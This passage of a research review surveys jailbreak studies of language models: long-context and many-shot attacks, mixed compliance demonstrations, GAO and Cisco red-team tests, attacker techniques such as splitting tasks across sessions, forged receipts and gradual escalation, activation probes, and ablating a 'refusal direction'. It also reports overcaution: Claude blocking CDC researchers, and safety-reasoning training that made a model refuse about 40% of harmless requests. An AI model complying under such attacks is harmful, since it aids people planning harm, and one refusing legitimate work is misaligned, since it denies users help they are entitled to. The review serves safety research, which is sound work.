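Kim and colleagues concluded that the length of the context matters more than its content. They tested six open models from 2024 on 50 harmful requests, chosen because models refused them when asked plainly. They filled the context with harmful demonstrations, harmless ones, essays or meaningless text, up to about 131,000 tokens. To separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples, they filled the same space with 128 long demonstrations, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. The results tracked the length of the context more closely than the number of demonstrations.

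In most of these tests, the prompt also began with an adversarial instruction, which told the model to drop its restrictions. Kim and colleagues also tested harmful demonstrations with an ordinary instruction, but they did not do this for the other kinds of text. The table shows success rates in per cent at full length.

| Model | Harmful demonstrations, ordinary instruction | Harmful demonstrations, adversarial instruction | Harmless demonstrations, adversarial instruction | Essays, adversarial instruction |
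|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.0 | 86.6 | 70.8 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.0 | 84.8 | 33.1 | 14.7 |

The rise near $2^{17}$ tokens is large in only two of the six models. With the ordinary instruction, doubling the context from about 64,000 tokens to full length took Qwen2.5-7B from 10% to 92% and Llama-3.1-70B from 4% to 78%. All six models have a context limit of about 128,000 tokens, so the rise might depend on that particular length or on approaching a model's limit, whatever that limit is.

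Content still made a large difference at full length. On Llama-3.1-70B, harmful demonstrations succeeded more than twice as often as harmless ones and almost six times as often as essays. Meaningless prose succeeded even more often than harmful demonstrations, so harmfulness can't be the whole explanation. Length alone can't explain the results either, because all four kinds of text would then have had similar success rates.

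The best evidence that harmless text can weaken refusal comes from much shorter contexts. With the adversarial instruction and no demonstrations, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 3% of requests. Adding one harmful demonstration raised this to 47%, and adding one harmless demonstration instead raised it to 83%. A single demonstration adds only about 250 tokens, so length is an unlikely cause. With 256 demonstrations of either kind, the rate was back to 4% or less. Harmful demonstrations may help the model recognize that the next request is harmful, while a harmless one only shows an assistant following instructions, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

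Unlike Anil and colleagues, Kim and colleagues also found no advantage in mixing topics. Kim and colleagues took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones with a model that had no safety training. Kim and colleagues suggest that examples may work better when the model has not seen anything like them. In their tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, variety did matter. The attack succeeded 31% of the time with 512 different harmful demonstrations and 0.8% of the time with 512 copies of a single one.

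### Three hypotheses about mixed demonstrations

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, varied the content directly. Their demonstrations always showed the assistant complying, but some of the requests were harmful and others harmless. With $N_h$ harmful and $N_b$ harmless demonstrations, they compared three hypotheses about the probability of complying with a final harmful request:

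- Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns that the assistant complies, whatever the request, so $P=f(N_h+N_b)$.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, harmless examples tell the model nothing new, so $P=f(N_h)$.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, $P=f(N_h,N_b)$. Harmless examples may then raise compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

One experiment tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, running each request twice with different demonstrations. With no demonstrations, compliance was 10.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, 15.7% for OLMo-3.1-32B, 22.4% for Gemma-4-31B and 33.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

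Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis by varying the share of harmful demonstrations while holding the total fixed, at values from four to 128. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, which rules out the hypothesis for those models. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied in any condition. The differences between its conditions were small, and were no longer significant when the harmless requests were rewritten versions of the harmful ones with a similar sentence structure.

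Dai and Patel then fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones, and fitted the model

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(N_h+1)+\beta_2\log(N_b+1).$$

The harmful-count hypothesis predicts that $\beta_2$ is zero. A positive value means amplification and a negative one means dilution. The last column below is calculated from the coefficients.

| Model | $\beta_2$ | Odds of compliance with 31 harmless demonstrations, relative to none |
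|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.2010 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1782 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.0118 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.0319 | 1.12 |

For Gemma, going from no harmless demonstrations to 31 changes $\log(N_b+1)$ from 0 to $\log 32$, which is about 3.47. The odds are therefore multiplied by

$$e^{-0.201\times3.47}\approx0.50.$$

A compliance rate of 50% would fall to about 33%, and a rate of 10% to about 5%. Because the model uses a logarithm, halving the odds again would take 1,023 harmless demonstrations in total. These figures assume natural logarithms, which such models usually use. With base-10 logarithms, 31 demonstrations would lower the odds by only about a quarter.

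Dai and Patel put the harmless demonstrations first, so adding more of them didn't move the harmful ones further from the final request, and the dilution must have another cause. They suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges reinforce the character of a "helpful and harmless" assistant. This effect can outweigh that of 16 harmful demonstrations. When 48 harmless ones came before them, Llama complied 10.5 points less often than with no demonstrations.

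#### Recency

The order of the demonstrations also had a large effect. With 32 demonstrations of each kind, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last. Putting them first lowered compliance by about 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Putting them in the middle gave nearly the same result as putting them first, so compliance depended on whether any harmful demonstrations were close to the final request. The order hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues similarly found that refusals lowered later compliance most when they came late in the conversation.

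#### Copying the format

A model can also copy the form of a demonstration without copying its compliance. When every demonstrated answer began with the same neutral label, Llama used that label in 86.9% of its refusals. Gemma almost never used a demonstrated opening when it refused. Llama kept copying the format even in the mixtures that lowered its compliance. This is a further reason to be careful with log-probabilities, because copying the format makes the written answers more likely.

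Demonstrated answers that opened with cheerful agreement raised compliance by 9 to 16 points for Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points for Gemma. In 2023, Wei and colleagues attributed the effect of prescribed openings to competing objectives. That explanation would predict the rise but not the fall. Dai and Patel suggest that Gemma may have recognised the opening phrase as a sign of manipulation.

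### Training stages and preference optimisation

OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could look for the stage at which harmless demonstrations stopped having an effect. First, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimisation then makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

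After supervised fine-tuning, $\beta_2$ was +0.0919, so 31 harmless demonstrations raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. It was −0.0114 after preference optimisation and −0.0118 after reinforcement learning, and neither value was distinguishable from zero. Judging from the published p-values, the drop at preference optimisation is about ten standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

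Supervised fine-tuning appears to have left OLMo with a general tendency to cooperate, which harmless examples could strengthen. Preference optimisation then appears to have separated this tendency from the model's response to harmful requests. However, the comparison covers only one training run, and preference optimisation introduced new data as well as a new method, either of which could have caused the change.

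Kim and colleagues found a different shift in Llama-3.1-8B. Before post-training, harmful demonstrations raised compliance more than harmless ones, but the reverse was true in the finished model, which also received the adversarial instruction. They compared only the start and end of post-training, so their result doesn't show which stage caused the shift.

### How far the two studies conflict

Kim and colleagues found that harmless text could weaken refusal, while Dai and Patel found that it strengthened refusal in two models and had little effect in the others. The choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and harmless text made it refuse less in the first study and more in the second.

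The adversarial instruction is the most likely reason for the difference. Kim and colleagues always included one when they tested harmless text, while Dai and Patel never used one. A harmless exchange may make a model more likely to follow whatever role the prompt has already set up, whether an unrestricted assistant or an ordinary one. That would explain both results and the large effect of a single harmless exchange on Llama-3.1-70B.

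The choice of requests also limited what Kim and colleagues could find. They kept only requests that models refused when asked plainly, so with an ordinary instruction, compliance started at 2% or less and could hardly fall further. Dai and Patel's models started at between 10% and 34%. Harmless demonstrations could therefore have the same protective effect in both studies, but one that is detectable only in Dai and Patel's.

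The two studies also cover different context lengths. Dai and Patel cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters, so 128 of them total at most 256,000 characters, or roughly 64,000 tokens. The sharp rise in Kim and colleagues' data comes after that point. Within Dai and Patel's range, lengthening the context with harmless text did not greatly increase compliance in any finished model, which is evidence against length as a general cause.

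The format of the demonstrations may also matter. Dai and Patel presented them as real earlier turns, while Kim and colleagues appear to have written them as plain text with labels for the two speakers. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama-3.1-8B became far less responsive to harmful demonstrations when they lacked real turn markers. This could be why hundreds of harmful demonstrations had no effect on that model in Kim and colleagues' tests, while 48 were enough in Ackerman and Panickssery's.

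Scoring probably explains less. Dai and Patel used the WildGuard classifier to detect refusals and counted everything else as compliance, including confused replies. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was right on about 96% of 500 sample replies, but they don't report a separate check on replies from very long contexts. If models became incoherent near their context limit, some of the replies counted as successes at those lengths may contain nothing harmful.

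Content and order affect compliance in contexts of up to about 64,000 tokens. Near their context limit, some models also seem to have a weakness that doesn't depend on an adversarial instruction, at least when the demonstrations are harmful. To find out whether harmless text can trigger this weakness, researchers would need to repeat the longest tests with an ordinary instruction and with models with different context limits.

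The instruction in the system message can also change the effect of a few examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, added example exchanges to two kinds of protective system message and tested six known jailbreaks. When the message described the model as a safe assistant, the examples raised the rate of safe replies by 2.0% on average. When the message gave the model the task of answering safely, they lowered the rate by 6.6% on average and by up to 21.2%. Wang and colleagues argue that the examples draw attention away from the task instruction. But extra text should also draw attention away from a role description, so their argument explains the fall better than the difference between the two messages.

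### Long documents and agent tasks

People more often fill a long context with documents than with invented conversations. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on texts that either contained a harmful request in full or gave several pieces of information from which the models had to infer it. The rest of the text came from books and was up to 64,000 tokens long. The user's question was neutral and always the same.

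When the request appeared in full, the average share of safe replies fell from 100% with no added text to 95% at 64,000 tokens. When the model had to infer the request, the share fell from 55% to 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. Having to infer the request therefore reduced safe replies much more than adding text did. Results also differed widely between models. This table gives the percentage of safe replies, with the last two columns averaged over three ways of dividing up the information.

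| Model | Stated in full, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no added text | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98 | 91 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 8 | 22 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (thinking) | 100 | 44 | 60 |

A safe reply here is any reply below the judge's top score for harm, which includes partial help and failed attempts as well as refusals. Some models may look safer in longer texts because they can no longer infer the request from its pieces. GPT-OSS-20B could still do this at 64,000 tokens, where it worked out at least 95% of comparable harmless requests but gave safe replies to only 40% to 53% of the inferred harmful ones. This resembles mismatched generalisation, except that the unfamiliar feature is where the request comes from rather than its language or grammar.

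Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found in *When Refusals Fail* that longer contexts can raise or lower refusal rates, depending on the model. They gave models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of random text after the task. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to half its starting level according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length they tested.

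Grok's score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero at 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate didn't make it more dangerous. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its new refusals. Performance fell less when the added text came before the task rather than after it. Studies of long contexts need harmless tasks as a control, because researchers may otherwise mistake a loss of ability for a change in safety.

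### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models also lengthen the context by writing out their reasoning before they reply, but they can use that reasoning to consider whether to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that such a model could decide to refuse at any point in its reasoning, whereas older models mostly decided around the start of the reply.

In Fu and colleagues' tests, more reasoning helped considerably. With inferred requests and 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe replies 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. With no added text, the figures were 72%, 91% and 92%. Fu and colleagues also sorted GPT-OSS-20B's replies at 16,000 tokens by what its written reasoning showed:

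| Reasoning effort | Average length (characters) | Safe | Complied without recognising the harm | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from replies in which the model had previously failed to notice the harm. Extra reasoning gives the model more chance to work out a request that it has to infer. It may help less when the harm is already plain, which could be why it made so little difference to role-play in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-14B. These categories are only a rough guide, because the written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the reply.

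Other evidence suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues report that, whichever protective system message they tried, models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks in reasoning mode. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that an internal signal associated with refusal in Qwen3-14B weakened as reasoning about an unrelated puzzle grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens.

The subject of the model's reasoning may explain part of the disagreement. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the model used some of its extra reasoning to work out the request, while reasoning about a puzzle only adds text between the request and the reply. An experiment could separate the effects of subject and length by keeping the length of the reasoning fixed and changing its subject.

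Training models to reason about safety also helps, but it can make them much more likely to refuse in general. Fu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two versions trained this way. Safe replies to inferred requests rose from 34.2% to 82.3% in one version and 55.0% in the other. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4% respectively.

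## Field tests, real conversations and comparisons across models

Most of the experiments described so far sent requests straight to a model. Tests of finished products such as ChatGPT, which add classifiers and account bans, show what a determined person can get in practice. They reveal less about why a request succeeds or fails, because testers often can't tell which safeguard responded.

### Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office

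In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced feasible information for planning an attack, each in under 12 hours. Investigators gave two platforms a scenario about mass casualties and the other two a scenario about economic damage. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that they assigned the scenarios at random, ran each platform once and did not disclose which platform gave which result.

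According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, the investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. Their prepared prompts, which came from academic studies, the research organisation MITRE and the US standards agency NIST, failed on every platform, so they improvised follow-ups based on each system's answers. They planned to stop each test as soon as the platform gave them something that might work, or after 24 working hours if it hadn't.

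All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed text or suspended the account, but some of these measures came too late to matter. Brinsa writes that one company suspended GAO's account after testing had ended and two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day. GAO couldn't tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors.

The investigators succeeded in all four tests, but four tests is a small sample. If every test had the same probability of success, a 95% interval for that probability would run from about 40% to 100%. Anthropic objected to GAO's comparison of the models, and one test per platform is too few to rank them. The investigators also kept trying until they succeeded, so the result is closer to a success rate over many attempts than to the probability that a model complies on a single attempt.

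OpenAI's own count shows how far apart those two measures can be. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy, which is 0.92%. If each response had independently had that probability of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be

$$1-(1-0.0092)^{325}\approx95\%.$$

This is only an illustration, because responses within a conversation aren't independent, but it shows that a system can respond acceptably more than 99% of the time and still fail a test like GAO's. The 325 ChatGPT responses probably also include answers to harmless questions. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts by outcome and found that about a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections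 towards something less harmful. If a third of the ChatGPT responses were also harmless answers, three failures would be 1.4% of the rest.

GAO withheld its prompts for safety reasons, so outsiders can't examine which features they had. Even with the prompts, it would be hard to tell which features worked. Investigators try something else after a firm refusal and ask for more after a partial answer, so their later messages depend on how the model responded to the earlier ones. A technique could appear in every successful conversation merely because the investigators used it after a model had begun to cooperate.

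### Cisco's tests of chatbots and of the models behind them

Researchers at Cisco, a networking company, needed much less time than GAO allowed. In the July news article *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (2026) reports that they got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering conversations towards the restricted subject. This shows that the safeguards can fail quickly, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of conversations in which the same approach did not work.

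Constantin also reports the opposite error, in which Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Stricter safeguards could prevent more failures of the kind Cisco found, but they would probably also block more legitimate researchers.

The article's headline gives attack success rates as high as 88%. That figure matches the highest rate in a different Cisco study, published two months earlier, which was for a version of Grok. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 commercial models without the system messages and content filters of the finished products. Each model received 2,006 single-message prompts, and the 15 models together received 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table shows success rates in per cent for nine of the models. The single-message rates for Amazon's three Nova models were calculated by subtracting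 the published differences from the multi-turn rates.

| Model | Single messages | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

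Conley and Chang conclude that a model's single-message rate is a poor guide to its multi-turn rate. Nova 2 Lite complied with a third of the single messages but had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. The two tests used different prompts, so the difference between a model's two rates doesn't measure the effect of extra turns, as controlled experiments on earlier turns can. The researchers also chose some prompts because they were known to work well, and some prompts concern fairly mild content such as profanity.

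The multi-turn rates are less precise than the number of attacks suggests, because the 6,986 attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the margin of error is about ±2.9 points if the roughly 466 attacks are treated as independent, and ±6.3 points if all the attacks in a conversation had the same outcome. The true margin is between these two. With either margin, Gemini 3 Pro was much more vulnerable than any Claude model in this test, but the order of the eight models with rates between 8% and 16% is largely uncertain.

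The cleanest comparison in the study was between Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning, since the prompts and scoring stayed the same. Switching on reasoning divided the odds that an attack succeeded by about 10 for multi-turn attacks and by 1.6 for single messages. Chowdhury and colleagues found a far smaller benefit when they switched on reasoning for Qwen3-14B under role-play, though outsiders can't see what else Grok's reasoning setting changes inside xAI's service.

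The choice of model mattered more than the choice of multi-turn strategy. Averaged over the models, success rates ranged only from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Within each of the five strategies, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Success also varied widely with the subject of the request, averaging from 3.7% to 61.3% across content categories with at least 50 attacks.

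### Common features and effective features

Records of real misuse show what attackers actually type, which may differ from what researchers expect when they design tests. In 2026 Cisco's security research group, Talos, read attackers' prompt logs. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers got past safeguards by dividing a task across several sessions and by making claims of ownership. Unlike a new turn in the same conversation, each new session starts with an empty context, so a model or classifier that sees only the current session can't put the pieces together.

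Campbell and colleagues found that models refused legitimate security requests more often when users said they were authorised. This seems to conflict with the finding about ownership, but the logs show only that such claims occur in attacks that succeeded, not whether the same attacks would have failed without the claims or how many other attacks failed with them. The models and requests were also different.

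For a feature $F$, the share of successful attacks that contain it is

$$P(F\mid\text{success})=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(\text{success})}.$$

This share can be high because the feature works well or because attackers use it often, which makes $P(F)$ large. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle payments, has data on both. It replayed recorded attack sessions and counted the payments an agent made that broke the agent's rules. The table covers the multi-turn sessions at three middle difficulty levels, with no protection beyond the model itself. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

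| Type of attack | Attempts | Share of attempts | Successes | Share of successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of authority | 17,666 | 51% | 13 | 10% | 0.07% |
| Plain requests for a transfer | 12,730 | 36% | 3 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Forged receipts | 2,183 | 6% | 112 | 86% | 5.1% |
| Three other types | 2,334 | 7% | 2 | 2% | 0.09% |

Claims of authority made up half the attempts but worked about once in 1,400 tries. Forged receipts were rare, but their success rate was about 70 times higher.

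Even these success rates don't measure how much each technique helps an attack succeed. Nearly all the successes with forged receipts came from one cluster of similar sessions. When the researchers sent the same type of attack as single messages, it worked once in 2,184 attempts, so its success depended on something about those conversations. Attackers also choose a technique to suit the target, and a technique they save for easy targets will look effective whether or not it helps. The rates themselves don't apply to chatbots, because they measure forbidden payments rather than harmful replies.

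Jailbreaks shared online are also a biased sample, because few people post prompts that failed. Without the failures, nobody can calculate any feature's success rate. Companies can also train their models on public prompts, so the most common features in an older collection may be the ones that current models resist best.

### Predicting success from the shape of a conversation

Records of both successful and failed attacks can help predict which attacks will succeed, even where they can't establish causes. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, tried to use the course of a conversation to predict whether a multi-turn jailbreak would succeed. An automated attacker held 7,525 conversations of up to eight turns with Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen2.5-7B, escalating gradually towards a harmful goal.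 A judge model scored 69.6% of the attacks as successful.

Ozmen and Majumdar converted each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its words or meaning. A conversation of $N$ messages is then a path through the points $v_1,\dots,v_N$, and its shape has measurable features. Two of them are the total length of the path and its directness:

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\lVert v_{i+1}-v_i\rVert,\qquad \eta\approx\frac{\lVert v_N-v_1\rVert}{L}.$$

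A value of $\eta$ close to 1 means the conversation moved almost straight from its opening to its end, and a low value means it wandered or doubled back.

With whole conversations, such features separated successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure) of 0.991, where guessing would give 0.5. This was a result of the experiment's design, because attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the eight-turn limit. Removing the number of turns from the data made almost no difference, since path length also increases with the number of turns.

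To remove this advantage, Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long. This left 2,926 conversations, 21.9% of them successes, and the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. It stayed above chance when the classifiers were given only the first two turns. Llama Guard 4, which detects harmful content rather than the shape of the conversation, did no better than chance on those two turns.

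This signal is real but weak. The best six-turn version caught 68% of the successful attacks, and 32% of the conversations it flagged were successful attacks. Given the share of attacks that succeeded, these figures imply that it also flagged about 40% of the failed ones. About 88% of all successful attacks ended before the sixth turn, so the test's sample left out the cases in which models complied fastest.

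The source of the signal is also unclear. The paths include the model's replies, so the first two turns may show only whether the model has started to cooperate. Ozmen and Majumdar also pooled four models, and if some resist better than others, a classifier could improve its predictions by recognising which model is replying. Testing each model separately, with and without its replies, would help identify the source. An early-warning system would also have to distinguish attacks from ordinary conversations, which this dataset cannot test because all 7,525 conversations were attacks.

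### How well one model's susceptibility predicts another's

Helm, Liu and Yang's study covers far more models than GAO's or Cisco's, though its newest ones date from 2025. The researchers sent 2,622 prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, from the small Llama 3.2 1B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt was the last message of a scripted multi-turn conversation, sent without the earlier turns. They wanted to know whether results from already tested models can replace most of the testing of a new one.

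Their method compares how models reply, without first deciding whether the replies are harmful. They turn the replies to $m$ prompts into vectors and stack each model's average vectors into a table $\mu$. The distance between models $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert.$$

Helm and colleagues use these distances to place the models on a map, usually with eight dimensions, where models with similar replies lie close together. They then estimate a new model's success rate from those of its neighbours. They repeatedly treated 50 models as known and 29 as new, leaving out three whose replies were incomplete.

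The best method combined the map, a new model's scores on only five prompts, and a standard statistical model of how difficult each prompt is. It missed the true success rate by 10.8 percentage points on average. For a model with a true rate of 50%, an estimate based only on the scores from five random prompts would miss by about 19 points on average.

The company behind a model is a useful but rough guide to its susceptibility. With five prompts, a simpler method that combined the map with the new model's own scores already predicted susceptibility better than the average of the same company's other models. With 50 prompts, less than 2% of the full set, Helm and colleagues could identify the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. The simpler method gave the new model's own scores a weight of 17% with one prompt and 84%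 with 50, so the other models help mainly when there is little direct evidence.

Models' replies to harmless prompts predicted their susceptibility about as well as their replies to a typical category of harmful prompts. A model's tendency to comply is therefore correlated with how it replies in general, perhaps because both reflect its size and post-training. This correlation is across a very mixed group of models, and prediction would probably be harder among a few frontier models that are more alike.

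Helm and colleagues also used the map to choose defences. They looked for additions to the prompt that made each model safer, then tried them on other models. Using the defence that worked best for a model's nearest neighbour on the map reduced successful attacks by 4.1% more than using one from the same company's models. Defences developed on three representative models gave most of the available benefit.

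### Where current systems stand

The most recent comparable rates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come from Conley and Chang's study of May 2026. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 11% to 16% of the time on five Claude models, 12% to 25% on four GPT-5 models, and 73% on Gemini 3 Pro. All three companies have released newer models since then, and their products add safeguards that the study left out. GAO's tests and Cisco's test of chatbots show that those safeguards could also fail in the spring and summer of 2026, but neither produced a comparable rate.

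All four companies in GAO's report said they had improved their products since the tests. GAO tested the earlier versions, so its results can't show whether or how much the products improved. FedScoop quotes Anthropic as saying it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". That approach is sensible, but the combined safeguards still weren't enough in GAO's tests.

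Open-weight models have fewer layers of protection, since anyone who runs one on their own computers can leave out the developer's classifiers. In an earlier Cisco test of such models, published in November 2025, single-message attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average and multi-turn attacks 64%, according to Okoone's *Open-weight AI models that perform well in isolated tests collapse*. As in the later study, the gap may reflect different prompts as well as the extra turns.

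In July 2026, the security company Mindgard got two leading Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, past their safety limits, according to *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026). Mindgard's founder said that once jailbroken, the models were willing to discuss any topic and even suggest other harmful ones. If so, the jailbreak affected the rest of the conversation, not just one request. Moonshot told the BBC that it was discussing the findings with Mindgard, and it has begun an internal review.

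Progress is hard to measure from tests like these because the products keep changing. Between two tests, a company can replace the model, retrain a classifier or edit the system message, and the testers may have learned new techniques. Rerunning a fixed set of recorded conversations on each new version would show whether the product had changed, but a company could train against those conversations without fixing the underlying weakness. A better programme would also give each version to new testers for the same amount of time, and record separately whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the exchange.

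## Measurements and edits inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can measure and edit its internal activity, while people who test a commercial product usually see only its replies.

### Vectors at token positions

A model represents each token it reads as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It updates these vectors in a series of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). In each layer, attention brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

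Information moves only forwards through the text, so the vectors at a request can reflect what comes before it but nothing that follows. The vectors at the assistant-start position, where the model begins its reply, can reflect the whole prompt. Role-play instructions placed after the request can therefore change the vectors at the assistant-start position but not those at the request.

A property such as harmfulness often corresponds roughly to a direction in this space. If $\hat r$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction, the dot product $\langle h,\hat r\rangle$ measures how far a vector $h$ extends along it. A linear probe similarly multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a cut-off.

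### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded each model's vectors at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then trained probes on these vectors to predict whether the attack would succeed. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were right over 80% of the time on two Llama models and a Mistral model, and at least 70% on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 7B.

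To test whether the probes had found something that all jailbreaks share, Kirch and colleagues trained them on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth. Accuracy on the unseen method averaged under 70% in most cases and was often worse than guessing. The exception was the Mistral model, which they describe as not fine-tuned for safety.

If every successful jailbreak produced the same strong signal in the model's activations at the end of the prompt, a probe trained on nine methods should have recognised it in the tenth. The probes' failure to do so is evidence against this simple form of a single common cause. However, some methods worked far more often than others, so the probes may have learned to recognise the method instead of whatever made it work. Such a probe would fail on a new method even if all ten methods worked in the same way. A stricter test would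 use as many successes as failures from each method, so that recognising the method would not help a probe predict success.

However, when Kirch and colleagues used the probes to guide edits to the models' activity, compliance moved in the predicted direction, so the probes had measured something that affects replies. Edits towards refusal worked about as well as ordinary safety fine-tuning. Non-linear probes gave larger and more reliable effects than linear ones, so a single direction probably misses part of what determines success.

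### The refusal direction

Much of this research builds on a 2024 result about a single direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's vectors over a set $\mathcal H$ of 128 harmful requests and a set $\mathcal B$ of 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

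$$r=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal H}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal B}h(x).$$

Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each request, such as its topic, and leaves what the harmful requests have in common. They calculated this difference at several layers and token positions after the request and kept the one with the clearest effect on refusal.

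Adding this direction to the models' internal activity made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made models stop refusing most harmful requests. These results show that the direction influences refusal and doesn't merely accompany it.

The title's claim that refusal depends on a single direction is less well supported. With that direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of HarmBench requests when it had no system message, but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. Something other than this direction could therefore still stop the model from complying. Qwen 7B complied with about three-quarters of the requests with or without its default system message.

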